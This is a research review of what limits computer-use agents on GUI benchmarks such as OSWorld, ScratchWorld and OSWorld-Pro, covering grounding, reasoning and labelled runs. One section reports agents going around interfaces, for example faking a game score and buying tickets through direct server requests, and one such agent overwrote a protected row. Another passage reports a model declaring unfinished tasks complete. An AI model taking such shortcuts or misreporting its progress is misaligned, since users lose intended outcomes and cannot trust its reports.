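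The harness also adds delay. *cua-speedrun* (2026) found that OSWorld's software sleeps for two seconds after every action, while carrying out a click and fetching the screenshot take only about half a second. OSWorld 2.0 pauses for three seconds. A shorter pause would speed up every step but raise the risk of capturing a screen that is still loading. On the Galaxy phone, the median time from action to next screenshot was 2.0 seconds, and one step in ten took more than 5.2 seconds. If those times reflect how long the applications needed, a fixed two-second pause would be too short about half the time and longer than needed for much of the rest.

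## Experiments that replace or correct one part of the agent

The most direct evidence on the bottleneck comes from changing one stage of the agent and keeping everything else the same. In 2025, using a separate model for clicking more than doubled one agent's score on OSWorld. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the bottleneck is dragging in one program and missing commands in another setting, and they give little evidence that it is missing knowledge of the procedure.

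### How a correction measures a stage

Suppose an agent completes a task only if it makes the right decisions, which happens with probability d, and also finds its targets, which happens with probability g. If the two are independent, it completes a share g × d of its tasks. With perfect grounding it would complete a share d, so the gain is

d − g × d = d × (1 − g).

An agent with d = 0.6 and g = 0.4 completes 24% of its tasks, and perfect grounding would add 36 percentage points. If d were 0.2, it would add only 12 points, because most of the corrected clicks would carry out a bad plan. If d were 0.6 and g were 0.95, it would add 3 points.

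*GUI-Primitives* supplied a perfect answer for one stage by marking the candidate elements on the screenshot, but few experiments do this. Most swap in a better but fallible component, so the gain tends to underestimate how much errors at that stage reduce performance. Some replace the whole interface, which removes several sources of error at once and makes it harder to attribute the gain to any one of them.

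### A better model for clicking

Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) report the best-known replacement experiment in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*. They trained a small grounding model, JEDI, and used it for the clicking, while general models with no special training for computer use did the planning. They added no other agent components, so that the change in score would come from the grounding.

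JEDI's training data includes 4 million synthetic examples. The researchers collected icons from code repositories, websites and program files. For controls such as sliders, they had language models write variations of the example code from interface libraries and rendered the results, which gave them the exact position of every element. Whole-screen layouts came from design files and from screenshots of earlier agent runs. They also paired instructions with unrelated screenshots to teach the model to refuse, but it rarely refused.

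The table shows success rates on OSWorld.

| Planner | Planner gives its own coordinates | JEDI-7B gives the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 27.0% |
| o3 | 23.0% | 51.0% |

The GPT-4o result with JEDI is an average of four runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the gain is far too large to be chance. With Aguvis-72B, a grounding model ten times the size of JEDI, GPT-4o reached only 17.0%.

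Poor clicking clearly lowered both planners' scores, but it wasn't the only limit on performance. With JEDI doing the clicking, replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 24 points, almost as much as the 28 points JEDI added to o3. Even the best combination failed about half the tasks.

Another of the team's tests shows that some apparent clicking errors come from gaps in knowledge. The team rewrote every instruction in OSWorld-G, their grounding benchmark, so that following it required no familiarity with the software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon beside the search settings bar. JEDI-7B's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 63.8%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model, rose from 46.5% to 59.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less than two points. A planner with knowledge of the software can therefore prevent some of a weak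 grounding model's errors by describing the target better.

In another test, Xie and colleagues trained on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the data. Accuracy rose without levelling off when they mixed icons, controls and layouts, but adding more of a single type gave inconsistent results. So in 2025, more data could still improve grounding.

The same replacement would probably gain much less now. An agent that already completes 86% of OSWorld's tasks can gain at most 14 points from any correction, and some of the remaining tasks are faulty. Current models also click more accurately than JEDI. JEDI-7B finds 39.5% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro and GPT-6 Astra finds 92.7%, so using JEDI for Astra's clicks would more likely lower Astra's score. The original gain may also be somewhat inflated. Whole-task success was measured on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, and some of JEDI's training screenshots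 came from agents' runs on those two benchmarks, so it had been trained on the same software.

### Telling the model where to look

A milder correction gives the model a hint about the position but leaves the clicking to it. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on static screenshots where the model has one action to bring a control to an exact setting, such as a slider to a given volume or a picker to a given date. Annotators drew one box around the whole control and another around the part the model has to hit to produce the right setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash hit the control in 36.4% of cases and the correct part in 10.0%.

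To test how much of this was a positioning problem, the researchers had a helper model describe the target and then predict a box around it, and they added both to the tested model's usual input. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose by an average of 14.9 percentage points. The 2025 paper calls this the effect of "ideal" localisation and concludes that the primary bottleneck for such agents is basic visual positioning.

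The positions were not ideal, because the helpers were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o alone succeeded on only 4.3% of the same test. The table averages success rates over phone, web and desktop screens. The 14.9 points match Gemini's average gain across the two helpers.

| Tested model | No hint | Hint from GPT-4o | Hint from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 25.8% | 24.1% |
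| OS-Atlas-7B | 10.0% | 14.4% | 18.7% |
| ShowUI-2B | 4.6% | 8.0% | 8.5% |

Gemini gained almost as much from its own hints as from GPT-4o's. It could often find the right region if it first described the target and drew a box, but it failed when it had to answer with a point straight away. The gain therefore comes more from a second look than from being told where the target is. On desktop screens, Gemini went from 0.7% to 15.4% with its own hints. Such a low baseline may partly reflect trouble with the answer format, as with the models whose scores fell sharply when Fu and colleagues changed the format for reporting a click. A description without a box made no difference on any platform.

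Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026) weakened the claim when they revised *FineState-Bench* in April 2026. They now refer to "localization hints" and say that the gain suggests substantial headroom from better grounding. They removed the statement that the main challenge is positioning rather than high-level planning, but they still call hitting the part of the control that changes its setting the dominant bottleneck for this kind of fine-grained interaction.

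The benchmark's design nearly guarantees that narrower claim. Its screenshots are static, so it doesn't execute clicks and instead takes the resulting setting from its annotations. A model that clicks the right region therefore gets the right result almost automatically, and each task takes only one action, so the model can't make planning errors. The researchers would also have learned little from a real oracle, because a model given the true box could click its centre and score near 100%.

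### Programming with and without the mouse

*See, Plan, Snap* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents an experiment that can separate planning from execution. Its benchmark, ScratchWorld, has 83 tasks in Scratch, a programming language for children in which the user builds a program by dragging blocks until they snap together. The tasks require changes to nine blocks on average. Some involve creating a new game or calculation, and others involve repairing or extending an existing project. A script runs the finished program and tests what it does.

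Each agent attempts the tasks in two modes. In one, it sees the screen and a list of elements with their positions, and has to click, drag and type. In the other, it sees the program as text and uses commands such as "add block" and "connect blocks", so it never has to drag anything.

| Model | With commands | With mouse and keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.3% | 6.0% |
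| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 13.3% |

The best score with the mouse was 14.5%, from Claude inside AWM, a framework that reuses procedures from earlier successes. Success fell least on tasks that involve little dragging. Claude's success rate fell from 75% to 25% on repairs and from 83% to zero on extensions.

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail, so the researchers also built 60 tasks that a single drag can complete. They tested each model with only the screenshot, with the screenshot and the true starting point, and with the screenshot and written rules of thumb about dragging blocks. The table shows success on one attempt.

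| Model | Plain screenshot | True starting point | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.7% | 35.0% | 28.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 1.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Giving GPT-5 the true starting point helped it complete only two more of the 60 tasks. Without help, it grabbed the right block 66.7% of the time and found the right place to drop it 32.5% of the time. The product, 21.7%, is close to its actual score, so the drop point limits it far more than the grab. By the same arithmetic, giving it the true drop point would have raised its success rate to about two thirds, but the researchers didn't test that. GPT-5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 35.0% of the tasks. Independent attempts would have given 55%, so it tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

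Oracle experiments are limited because supplying the correct answer for a stage removes that stage's errors only if the model uses the answer. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, for example, started from the right block only 56.7% of the time even with the true starting point in its input.

To check whether the models were misreading the screen, Zhang and colleagues asked 200 questions about still screenshots, such as whether two blocks are connected or what number a field contains. GPT-5 answered 90.5% correctly. The researchers conclude that models can work out the program and read the screen but fail at precise execution.

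The conclusion about planning is convincing, because the same model can build a working program with commands but not with the mouse. The conclusion about visual perception is weaker. Judging whether two blocks touch is easier than finding where to drop a third block so that it snaps into place, and a drag depends only on the second skill. The rules of thumb also raised GPT-5's accuracy at the drop point from 32.5% to 43.9%, which suggests that part of its problem was not knowing how Scratch accepts blocks. Command mode removes the need to drag, but it also gives the agent clean text instead of a picture and reduces the number of actions it needs.

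The study also includes a small follow-up to JEDI, which compares planners working alone with the same planners inside Agent S2, where a smaller model does the grounding. With the mouse, GPT-5 completed 11 tasks alone and 5 inside Agent S2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 7 and 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 5 and 6. The researchers attribute the pattern to the planners' own visual ability, which they judge to be weakest in Gemini. The differences for Claude and Gemini are only one task each, and Agent S2 changes the prompts as well as the clicking. Still, the result fits the expectation that a specialist model stops helping once the planner clicks better than it does.

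### The same tasks by screen and by command line

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, replaced the interface on a much wider range of software. They prepared 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications and tested two kinds of agent on them, using the same instruction, starting state and checking script for both. One kind could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The other worked from a command line and could change the result only through CLI-Anything, an open-source project that packages applications as sets of commands called skills. Both were instructed in their prompts not to write scripts that edit the files directly.

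| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |

Each of the three models tested both on the screen and at the command line did roughly twice as well or better on the screen. The command-line agents ran inside the coding tools Codex and Claude Code, so the harness differed as well as the interface.

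The researchers read 80 failed runs each from the best command-line agent and the best screen agent. They attributed 93.8% of the command-line failures to gaps in the skills. In Audacity, an audio editor, the commands could not reliably create a track of chapter labels, which the screen agents did through the ordinary menus. The researchers attributed 61.3% of the screen failures to carrying out the workflow, for example applying steps in the wrong order or stopping before a confirmation, and 38.7% to finding the right menu or control. They did not count missed clicks separately, so these shares can't show how many failures came from grounding errors.

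The researchers then tested both diagnoses. For the command line, they had GPT-5.5 compare the skills with the checking scripts. The skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. GPT-5.5 repaired the skills until they could satisfy every check, and the researchers reran the tasks.

| Type of work | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Original commands, GPT-5.5 | Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
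| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Engineering and 3D models | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Missing commands therefore lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 21 points. In practice, better skills could add at most that much, because the repairs used the checking scripts, which a developer would not have for new tasks. The model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 with the same original skills. Even with every needed command available, GPT-5.5 failed 31% of the tasks, presumably because it chose or combined commands wrongly.

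To test how well GPT-5.4 handles the screen, the researchers gave it the procedure for 176 tasks that depend on following a workflow. They rewrote the instructions to include the menu paths, the dialogs to confirm and the order of the steps. For example, the instructions for adding three named tracks in Audacity now included which menu held the command, how to rename a track and when to save. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task. The average share of checks it passed rose from 74.0% to 75.8%, and its time per task fell by a fifth.

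This experiment is the closest the literature has to an oracle for planning on ordinary desktop tasks, and its result fits poorly with the failure labels. If most failures had come from not knowing the workflow, a written workflow should have turned many of them into successes. The shorter times show that the model did use the steps. Zhou and colleagues infer that it still has to find the controls, keep track of its state and get through a long series of actions without a mistake. A fixed list can't fully replace planning, because it doesn't cover what to do when a click misses or an unexpected dialog opens. So the experiment shows that knowing the procedure in advance helps GPT-5.4 little on these tasks, but it doesn't show how much the model would gain from better decisions during the run.

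### Supplying names and positions of controls

TACTILE is a tool layer that supplies accessibility data and recognised text. As a correction, it falls between JEDI and a new interface, because the agent still operates the application itself. Liu and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex on macOS tasks with and without TACTILE, with a limit of 100 steps. Success rose from 41.1% to 50.0% with TACTILE. On tasks where the applications expose good accessibility data, it rose from 45.2% to 55.3%, and on the rest from 27.8% to 33.3%.

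With better information about targets, the agent scored about nine points higher but still failed half the tasks. Some of that gain may come from checking, because the layer also encourages the agent to confirm that each action worked. The researchers also report gains for three other agents on a subset of 96 tasks, but for each task they take the best result from three settings, including one without the tool. An agent with three tries will usually score higher than an agent with one, even if the tool does nothing.

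### Why the answer depends on the model and the task

The same correction can help one model much more than another. Supplying the true starting point for a drag raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score by 12 points and GPT-5's by three, since GPT-5 usually found the starting point anyway. Position hints instead helped the larger model more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 15 points and that of the much smaller ShowUI-2B by four, because ShowUI-2B made poor use of them. A correction produces a large gain only if the corrected stage was weak and the other stages are strong enough to benefit. Both conditions can change when a developer releases a better model.

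The choice of tasks matters as much. Building a program in Scratch requires dragging blocks, so an experiment there will show that dragging is the limit. Most OSWorld tasks need no dragging, while *FineState-Bench* includes only controls that need exact positions. If the 440 tasks of the screen and command-line comparison had come mainly from web browsing, the screen would have won easily, and a set built on engineering models would have favoured commands. An overall average partly reflects how many tasks of each type the researchers included.

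None of these experiments gave an agent perfect clicks or a perfect memory during a workflow of an hour or more. Corrections may help more in such workflows than on short tasks, because an error may cause a failure a hundred steps later. But they may help less if the agent forgets a constraint that accurate clicking cannot recover.

### Whether agents should avoid the screen

If clicking and dragging are unreliable, an agent can try to avoid them, and the strongest models increasingly do. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and direct work on files. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to these methods and about 37% to working through the screen.

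The argument for GPT-5.5's approach is that the user wants a result and doesn't care how the agent gets it, and a script doesn't miss a button or lose its place in a list of 40 rows. In the matched comparison, GPT-5.5 with repaired commands passed ten percentage points more tasks than the best screen agent and took 163 seconds per task instead of 456. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. The command-line agents created the pages, shapes and connecting lines directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks, Opus 4.7 on 31%, and MiniMax M3, which wavered most between the two approaches, on 45%. The researchers warn that each model ran once and that a model's style is tied to its general ability, so these figures don't show that working through code causes better results.

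*Computer use is far from solved* (2026) makes the opposing case. It comes from Steelman Labs, a start-up with an interest in the answer because it is developing a model to control interfaces directly. The paper argues that agents "mostly avoid the interface" because they can't use it as people do, and that this avoidance may be the real bottleneck. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, Opus 4.7 tried to set a game's score through the website's internal functions instead of playing. In another, both GPT-5.5 and Opus bought a train ticket by sending a request straight to the server. The company objects that some work can only be done through the interface, that going around it can have side effects the software's designers never planned for, and that working out a website's hidden functions takes more computation than clicking its button.

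When GPT-5.5 edited a purchase-order file directly, it overwrote a protected row as a side effect. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, the model's approach works less well when a constraint appears only in the visible workflow. The benchmark's websites are also copies hosted by the researchers, and a real bank or railway may well reject a request that doesn't come from its own page.

Steelman Labs overstates its other claims. It says that agents bypassed most tasks, but the benchmark's researchers found bypasses in a third of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It also says that current models can't use interfaces at a human level and that more computation won't change this. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra beat people on OS-Omni's Linux tasks using only a mouse and keyboard. The claim is better supported for phones and moving screens.

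Some tasks do seem better done through the screen. In the matched comparison, repairing the commands didn't help with web tasks, where GPT-5.5 stayed at 35.3% and GPT-5.4 reached 88.2% with a mouse. Software that exposes little to the accessibility tree also has to be worked by sight. Someone has to build and test the commands for each application, and the 37.6% coverage shows how incomplete they can be. For an agent that works mostly through code, such gaps may cause more failures than missed clicks do. Perfect clicking would help that agent only where it still has to use the screen, or where it chose a script because its clicking was unreliable.

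## Experiments that vary how much the model reasons

If agents fail because they plan badly or lose track of a task, reasoning more before each action might help. Researchers have tested this by changing how much a model reasons while keeping the task the same. When the instruction names the target, reasoning adds little to clicking accuracy and sometimes lowers it. Reasoning does help some models on live tasks, on instructions that describe a target by its position, and when the model can see where its last guess landed. Most of the tested models date from 2025, so the results may differ for the strongest current ones.

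### Ways to change the amount of reasoning

The cleanest comparison is to run the same model with reasoning on and off, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows. Some developers release separate versions of a model, such as the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL, but these also differ in training, so a performance gap between them may have other causes. Researchers can also cap the number of reasoning tokens, or train copies of one model with and without reasoning. An agent can use more computation without reasoning for longer by proposing several actions at each step and choosing one.

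### Six models on phone tasks

Zhang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?*, compared six models with and without reasoning. Two were commercial, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and four were open models. The study used three tests:

- the phone screenshots from ScreenSpot, where the model has to find one named target;
- AndroidControl, where the model sees a recorded screen and has to predict the action that a person took next;
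- AndroidWorld, a set of 116 live tasks on an Android device, where a program checks whether the agent completed the task.

On ScreenSpot, the commercial models answered in three formats: a box around the target in relative coordinates, a box in pixels, and a centre point. The table shows their accuracy.

| Answer format | Gemini, no reasoning | Gemini, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | Claude, reasoning |
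|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, relative coordinates | 50.2% | 21.5% | 27.5% | 11.4% |
| Box, pixels | 14.9% | 13.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Centre point | 53.0% | 23.3% | 6.4% | 14.9% |

Claude lost up to 30 points with reasoning, but its scores are suspiciously low even without it. Savarese and colleagues list the same model at 87.6% on ScreenSpot-v2, the corrected version of the test. The prompts in the phone study therefore hid most of Claude's clicking ability, much as a change of answer format did in the *GUI-Lens* experiments. The open models answered in their developers' own formats, and reasoning changed their scores much less, from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 1.1.

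On AndroidControl, reasoning raised accuracy by less than 1% on average. Zhang and colleagues examined the 67 cases that Claude got right without reasoning and wrong with it, and attributed about three quarters of them to the benchmark. In almost half of the 67, Claude chose a different action that would also have worked. In others, it tried to go back and check whether an earlier requirement had been met, which the benchmark counts as an error. The remaining quarter or so were Claude's errors, in which it misread the screen or reasoned correctly but gave an action that didn't match its reasoning.

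These faults can explain why reasoning appeared to hurt in those 67 cases, but they don't show that reasoning would help on a better test. AndroidControl also rejects valid alternatives from a model that doesn't reason, so fixing the scoring could raise results both with and without reasoning.

AndroidWorld avoids this problem because any route to the right final state counts as success. Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning there with three agent designs. On average across the designs, reasoning raised Claude's completion rate by 6.3 percentage points and GLM-4.5V's by 4.6. It lowered Gemini's by 2.7, Qwen3-VL-8B's by 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-4B's by 14.3. The smallest model tended to repeat itself while reasoning.

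Claude gained most from reasoning in the design that draws numbered boxes on the screenshot, where its completion rate rose from 55.2% to 64.7%. It completed 12 tasks that it had failed without reasoning and failed only one that it had completed, which is unlikely to be chance. Because the model picks a box by number, the gain can't come from better coordinates. It probably comes from choosing better actions. Nearly all of the gain was on easy tasks, where success rose from 40% to 56%, while the rate on hard tasks stayed at 16%. If Claude's main problem on hard tasks were too little thought before each step, we would expect reasoning to raise that rate.

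A small amount of reasoning may be enough for a single action. When the team capped the reasoning of GLM-4.6V on AndroidControl, accuracy was 70.3% with no reasoning, 71.6% with a 128-token cap and 70.4% with no cap. In this version of the test, the instruction describes the next step, so the model has little left to plan.

### Why reasoning can make a reliable step worse

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, found a similar loss on five datasets of recorded phone tasks. The Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B chose exactly the right action 60.4% of the time, and the Thinking version did so 55.0% of the time.

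To find out why, they ran small models 512 times on each of 3,438 single steps and measured how often each model made the right decision. Reasoning helped on steps where the model was often wrong without it. On steps where the model was nearly always right without it, reasoning made its choices more varied and therefore less accurate, and these steps accounted for most of the losses.

A made-up example shows how this can lower the overall score. Suppose 80% of steps are easy, and reasoning reduces accuracy on them from 95% to 88%. On the other 20%, it doubles accuracy from 20% to 40%. Overall accuracy then falls from 80% to 78.4%. But if the model may try each step eight times and needs only one right answer, the reasoning version scores 99.7% and the other 96.6%, because both versions almost always get at least one right answer on the easy steps. Qu and colleagues found the same reversal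 in their data, with the reasoning versions doing worse on one try and better when at least one of eight had to be right.

An agent can't use eight tries in this way unless something picks out the right one. Its actions also don't always follow its written reasoning. A panel of other models reviewed 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B and judged that the action contradicted the reasoning in about a quarter of them. GUI-Owl-7B was right in 18% of those steps, compared with 74% of the rest. In a sample of 108 contradictions, 61% involved the wrong kind of action, such as a scroll instead of a click, and 37% involved the wrong target.

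### Training models to click without reasoning

Several teams have concluded that a grounding model does better when it gives coordinates without reasoning first. Savarese and colleagues trained GTA1's grounding model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the click lands in the target's box and 0 when it misses. They also trained a version that earned an extra reward for writing its reasoning before the coordinates.

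| Training reward | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct click only | 50.1% | 92.4% | 67.7% |
| Correct click, with reasoning first | 46.9% | 93.2% | 67.0% |

Reasoning lowered the score by three points on the hardest test and barely changed it on the other two. The versions with and without reasoning often succeeded on different examples, which the team attributes to unstable training. The main argument against reasoning is therefore that it is slower and does not improve scores.

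The same team saw a benefit from reasoning on live tasks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on AndroidControl with and without reasoning, and both versions located targets about equally well. On AndroidWorld, the reasoning version completed 44% of tasks and the other completed 39%. AndroidWorld gives the model more to work out because it must also consider the goal and its earlier actions. But the five-point difference amounts to only about six of the 116 tasks, which could be chance.

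*UI-R1* trains a small model to reason less and less until it stops. Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, start by rewarding short correct answers relative to a length budget:

budget = p × (average length of the correct answers) + (1 − p) × (maximum length),

where p is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. Suppose six of eight answers are correct with an average of 100 tokens, and the maximum is 500. The budget is then 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 500 = 200 tokens. A correct answer of 100 tokens earns a length bonus of 0.75, and one of 400 tokens earns only 0.1. The model learns to write little on easy examples and keeps more room on hard ones. In the second half of training, it stops writing any reasoning and outputs only the answer.

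The final model from Lu and colleagues scored 33.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 29.8% when training kept long reasoning throughout and 32.1% when training left out reasoning from the start. An earlier version with reasoning scored 17.8%, but it was trained on just 136 examples, so most of the improvement over that version did not come from dropping the reasoning. Reversing the two training stages lowered the final model's score to 31.6%.

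*GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that models trained on long reasoning locate targets less accurately when their answers are longer. That correlation is weak evidence, because models may give longer answers on harder examples. A comparison of three ways to train the same small model is better evidence, since training on the long reasoning substantially reduced accuracy.

In all these tests the instruction names or describes the target, but *GUI-Perturbed* also used instructions such as "click the button above X", which require the model to infer the target. UI-TARS-1.5 scored 63 points lower on these than on direct instructions when it answered immediately, and 49 points lower when it reasoned first. Reasoning also helped Qwen2.5-VL, but GTA1 did worse with reasoning on every kind of instruction. GTA1 had learned to output only coordinates, and the researchers had to borrow a reasoning prompt from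 another model, so it may have done worse because the format was unfamiliar.

A similar split appears in agents that control a robot or other body. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that reasoning improved Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on perception and planning but lowered their success on precise actions such as alignment.

### Reasoning about a cursor the model can see

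One experiment found that reasoning helps a model locate a named target. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, built GUI-Cursor, which searches for the target by moving a cursor:

1. The harness draws a cursor in the middle of the screenshot.
2. The model writes down what the target looks like and where the cursor is relative to it, then gives a new position.
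3. The harness redraws the cursor there and shows the model the new picture.
4. The model moves the cursor again or outputs "stop", and the harness takes the final position as the click.

In one example, the task was to click "Edit Class Settings". After two moves, the model saw that the cursor was on the neighbouring "Class Defaults" button, reasoned that the correct button was to the left, and moved there.

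Training rewards a final position near the centre of the target. It penalises stopping outside the target, leaving the target after reaching it, ending farther from it than the first guess, and returning to the same point. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, accuracy fell significantly.

The feedback probably explains why this result differs from GTA1's. A model that reasons before its only guess has only the original screenshot to work from, and a longer description doesn't make the coordinates more precise. GUI-Cursor gets new evidence after each guess and uses its reasoning to compare the cursor with the target. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a possibility.

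A model also needs the skill to use the feedback. Without special training, GPT-4o's accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 rose from 17.5% to 25.5% when it could adjust the cursor over ten steps, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 36.3% with four moves. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B often couldn't tell whether a cursor was inside a red box on a white background unless the box was near the middle. GUI-Cursor, trained from the same model, did much better without training on that test.

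Most of GUI-Cursor's gain on small targets comes from zooming in, and little comes from repeated correction. On ScreenSpot-Pro, its first guess was right 45.3% of the time. The harness then cropped the screenshot around that guess, and accuracy rose to 56.0% after one more move and 56.5% with up to four. Only 9.4% of examples used more than one move after the crop. Similar cropping raised GTA1 from 50.1% to 54.0%. In 10.3% of GUI-Cursor's examples, the first guess was so far off that the crop left out the target, and GUI-Cursor can't zoom back out.

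OpenAI's o3 completed 57.1% of OSWorld tasks within 50 steps with GUI-Cursor, and 53.1% within 100 steps with GTA1's 7-billion-parameter model. With a second version of GUI-Cursor, which scored higher than the first on ScreenSpot-Pro, o3 completed only 55.2%. These differences are small and may partly reflect chance.

### Proposing several actions and choosing one

GTA1 also uses extra computation for planning. At each step, the planner proposes several next actions in parallel, and a judge, which can be the same model, picks the one that best fits the user's goal and the current screen. The harness executes only that action.

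With o3 as both planner and judge, using eight proposals per step instead of one raised success on OSWorld from 41.3% to 43.4% with a limit of 50 steps, and from 43.4% to 45.2% with a limit of 100. Each gain is about seven or eight tasks, about as much as two runs of the same agent can differ. The method helped a weaker model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, more. It did better with 32 proposals per step and a limit of 15 steps than with one proposal per step and a limit of 100.

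Whether the method helps depends on how reliable the planner already is. Suppose each proposal is right with probability p, independently, and the judge chooses correctly 80% of the time when the eight proposals include both right and wrong ones. If p is 0.5, the agent takes the right action about 80% of the time. If p is 0.95, all eight proposals are right in 66% of steps and the judge has to choose in the other 34%, so the agent is right 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.8 = 93% of the time, slightly less often than the planner alone. Real proposals also tend to share mistakes, and the judge can't choose a right action that the planner never proposed.

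The judge has to choose before it can see what any proposal would do, because many actions can't be undone. If the agent sends an email or overwrites a file by mistake, the judge can then only choose among actions that start from the resulting state. In test environments, researchers can reset a virtual machine and choose among complete attempts, as in the Agent S3 results on OSWorld, but a user's bank account can't be reset.

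### Reasoning also pays for checking and notes

Extra reasoning tokens can improve a plan, but they can also help an agent check its last action or write down a fact it will need later. Switching reasoning off removes all of these benefits, so a change in the score doesn't show which one mattered.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compared a reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart on 309 tasks, letting agents use programming tools as well as the screen. The tools raised the reasoning model's score and lowered the other's. The non-reasoning model invented tool names, ignored the spreadsheet tools and more often declared unfinished tasks complete. The reasoning model's outputs were six to seven times as long. The extra text may have helped it choose tools, notice that work remained, or both. The text may also have preserved facts the agent could no longer see, because the harness dropped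 old screenshots but kept the text record.

Qu and colleagues come closest to testing the value of such a record. They compared a standard task history with one that also included the model's own action and reasoning for each earlier step where its action was correct. The fuller history raised the accuracy of both the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.4 points. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the Instruct version gained 3.7 points and the Thinking version only 0.3. The Thinking versions therefore gained no more from the record than the Instruct versions. The tasks averaged only about 5 to 15 steps, so there was little to remember, and a workflow of several hundred steps might give a different result.

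A cleaner experiment would have a model reason before each action, and compare keeping that reasoning in its history with deleting it. The difference would measure how much access to earlier reasoning helps, separately from the effect of reasoning before each action.

Neither of the two large phone studies includes a commercial model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The closest evidence for more recent models comes from OSWorld 2.0, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed more checkpoints with more reasoning but did not finish more tasks. It may have made better decisions, checked more of its work or kept better notes, but the scores can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

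## What step-by-step records of agent runs show

A benchmark script checks only how a run ended. A step-by-step record includes every screenshot, every action and usually the model's reasoning, so a reader can look for the point where the agent went wrong. In the most detailed set of such records, about nine in ten clicks by the strongest models advance the task, while one weaker model wastes six in ten. Real users' requests and bug reports from released software reveal other causes of failure, including faults in the harness. Labels on these records are weaker evidence of cause than they look, because the mistake a reader can see is often not the one that made the run fail.

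### Labelling every step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, splits 305 Linux tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. The agent has to finish one subgoal before it can start the next. One task asks for a quarterly business review, which requires a spreadsheet with a chart, a report with a table taken from the spreadsheet, and at least five slides, one of which shows the chart. Some tasks use rarely tested programs, some need at least four applications, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux.

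Annotators went through runs that a model had already produced and answered four questions about each step:

- Which subgoal is the agent working on?
- Can it still complete that subgoal in this environment?
- Does the step make visible progress?
- Does the step complete the subgoal?

The 67,264 labels cover about 16,800 steps, with four labels per step. If a subgoal is to add a slide, clicking the "New Slide" button makes progress and probably completes the subgoal, while clicking just beside the button makes no progress. The annotators spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task, and a reviewer independently labelled every run before seeing the annotators' answers.

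At that price, people can't label every new model's runs, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. It reads a whole run, with up to hundreds of screenshots, in one request. The judge matched the human labels on whether the agent completed a subgoal for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the independent reviewers. The team also worried that the judge might favour GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs, but it ranked four Claude models above GPT-5.6 Sol.

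### Progress by type of action

The table shows how often each model completed every feasible subgoal in a task and, for each type of action, the share of its steps that made progress. Steps aimed at no subgoal, or at an impossible one, don't count.

| Model | Tasks with all subgoals done | Clicks | Drags and moves | Keyboard | Scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
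| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
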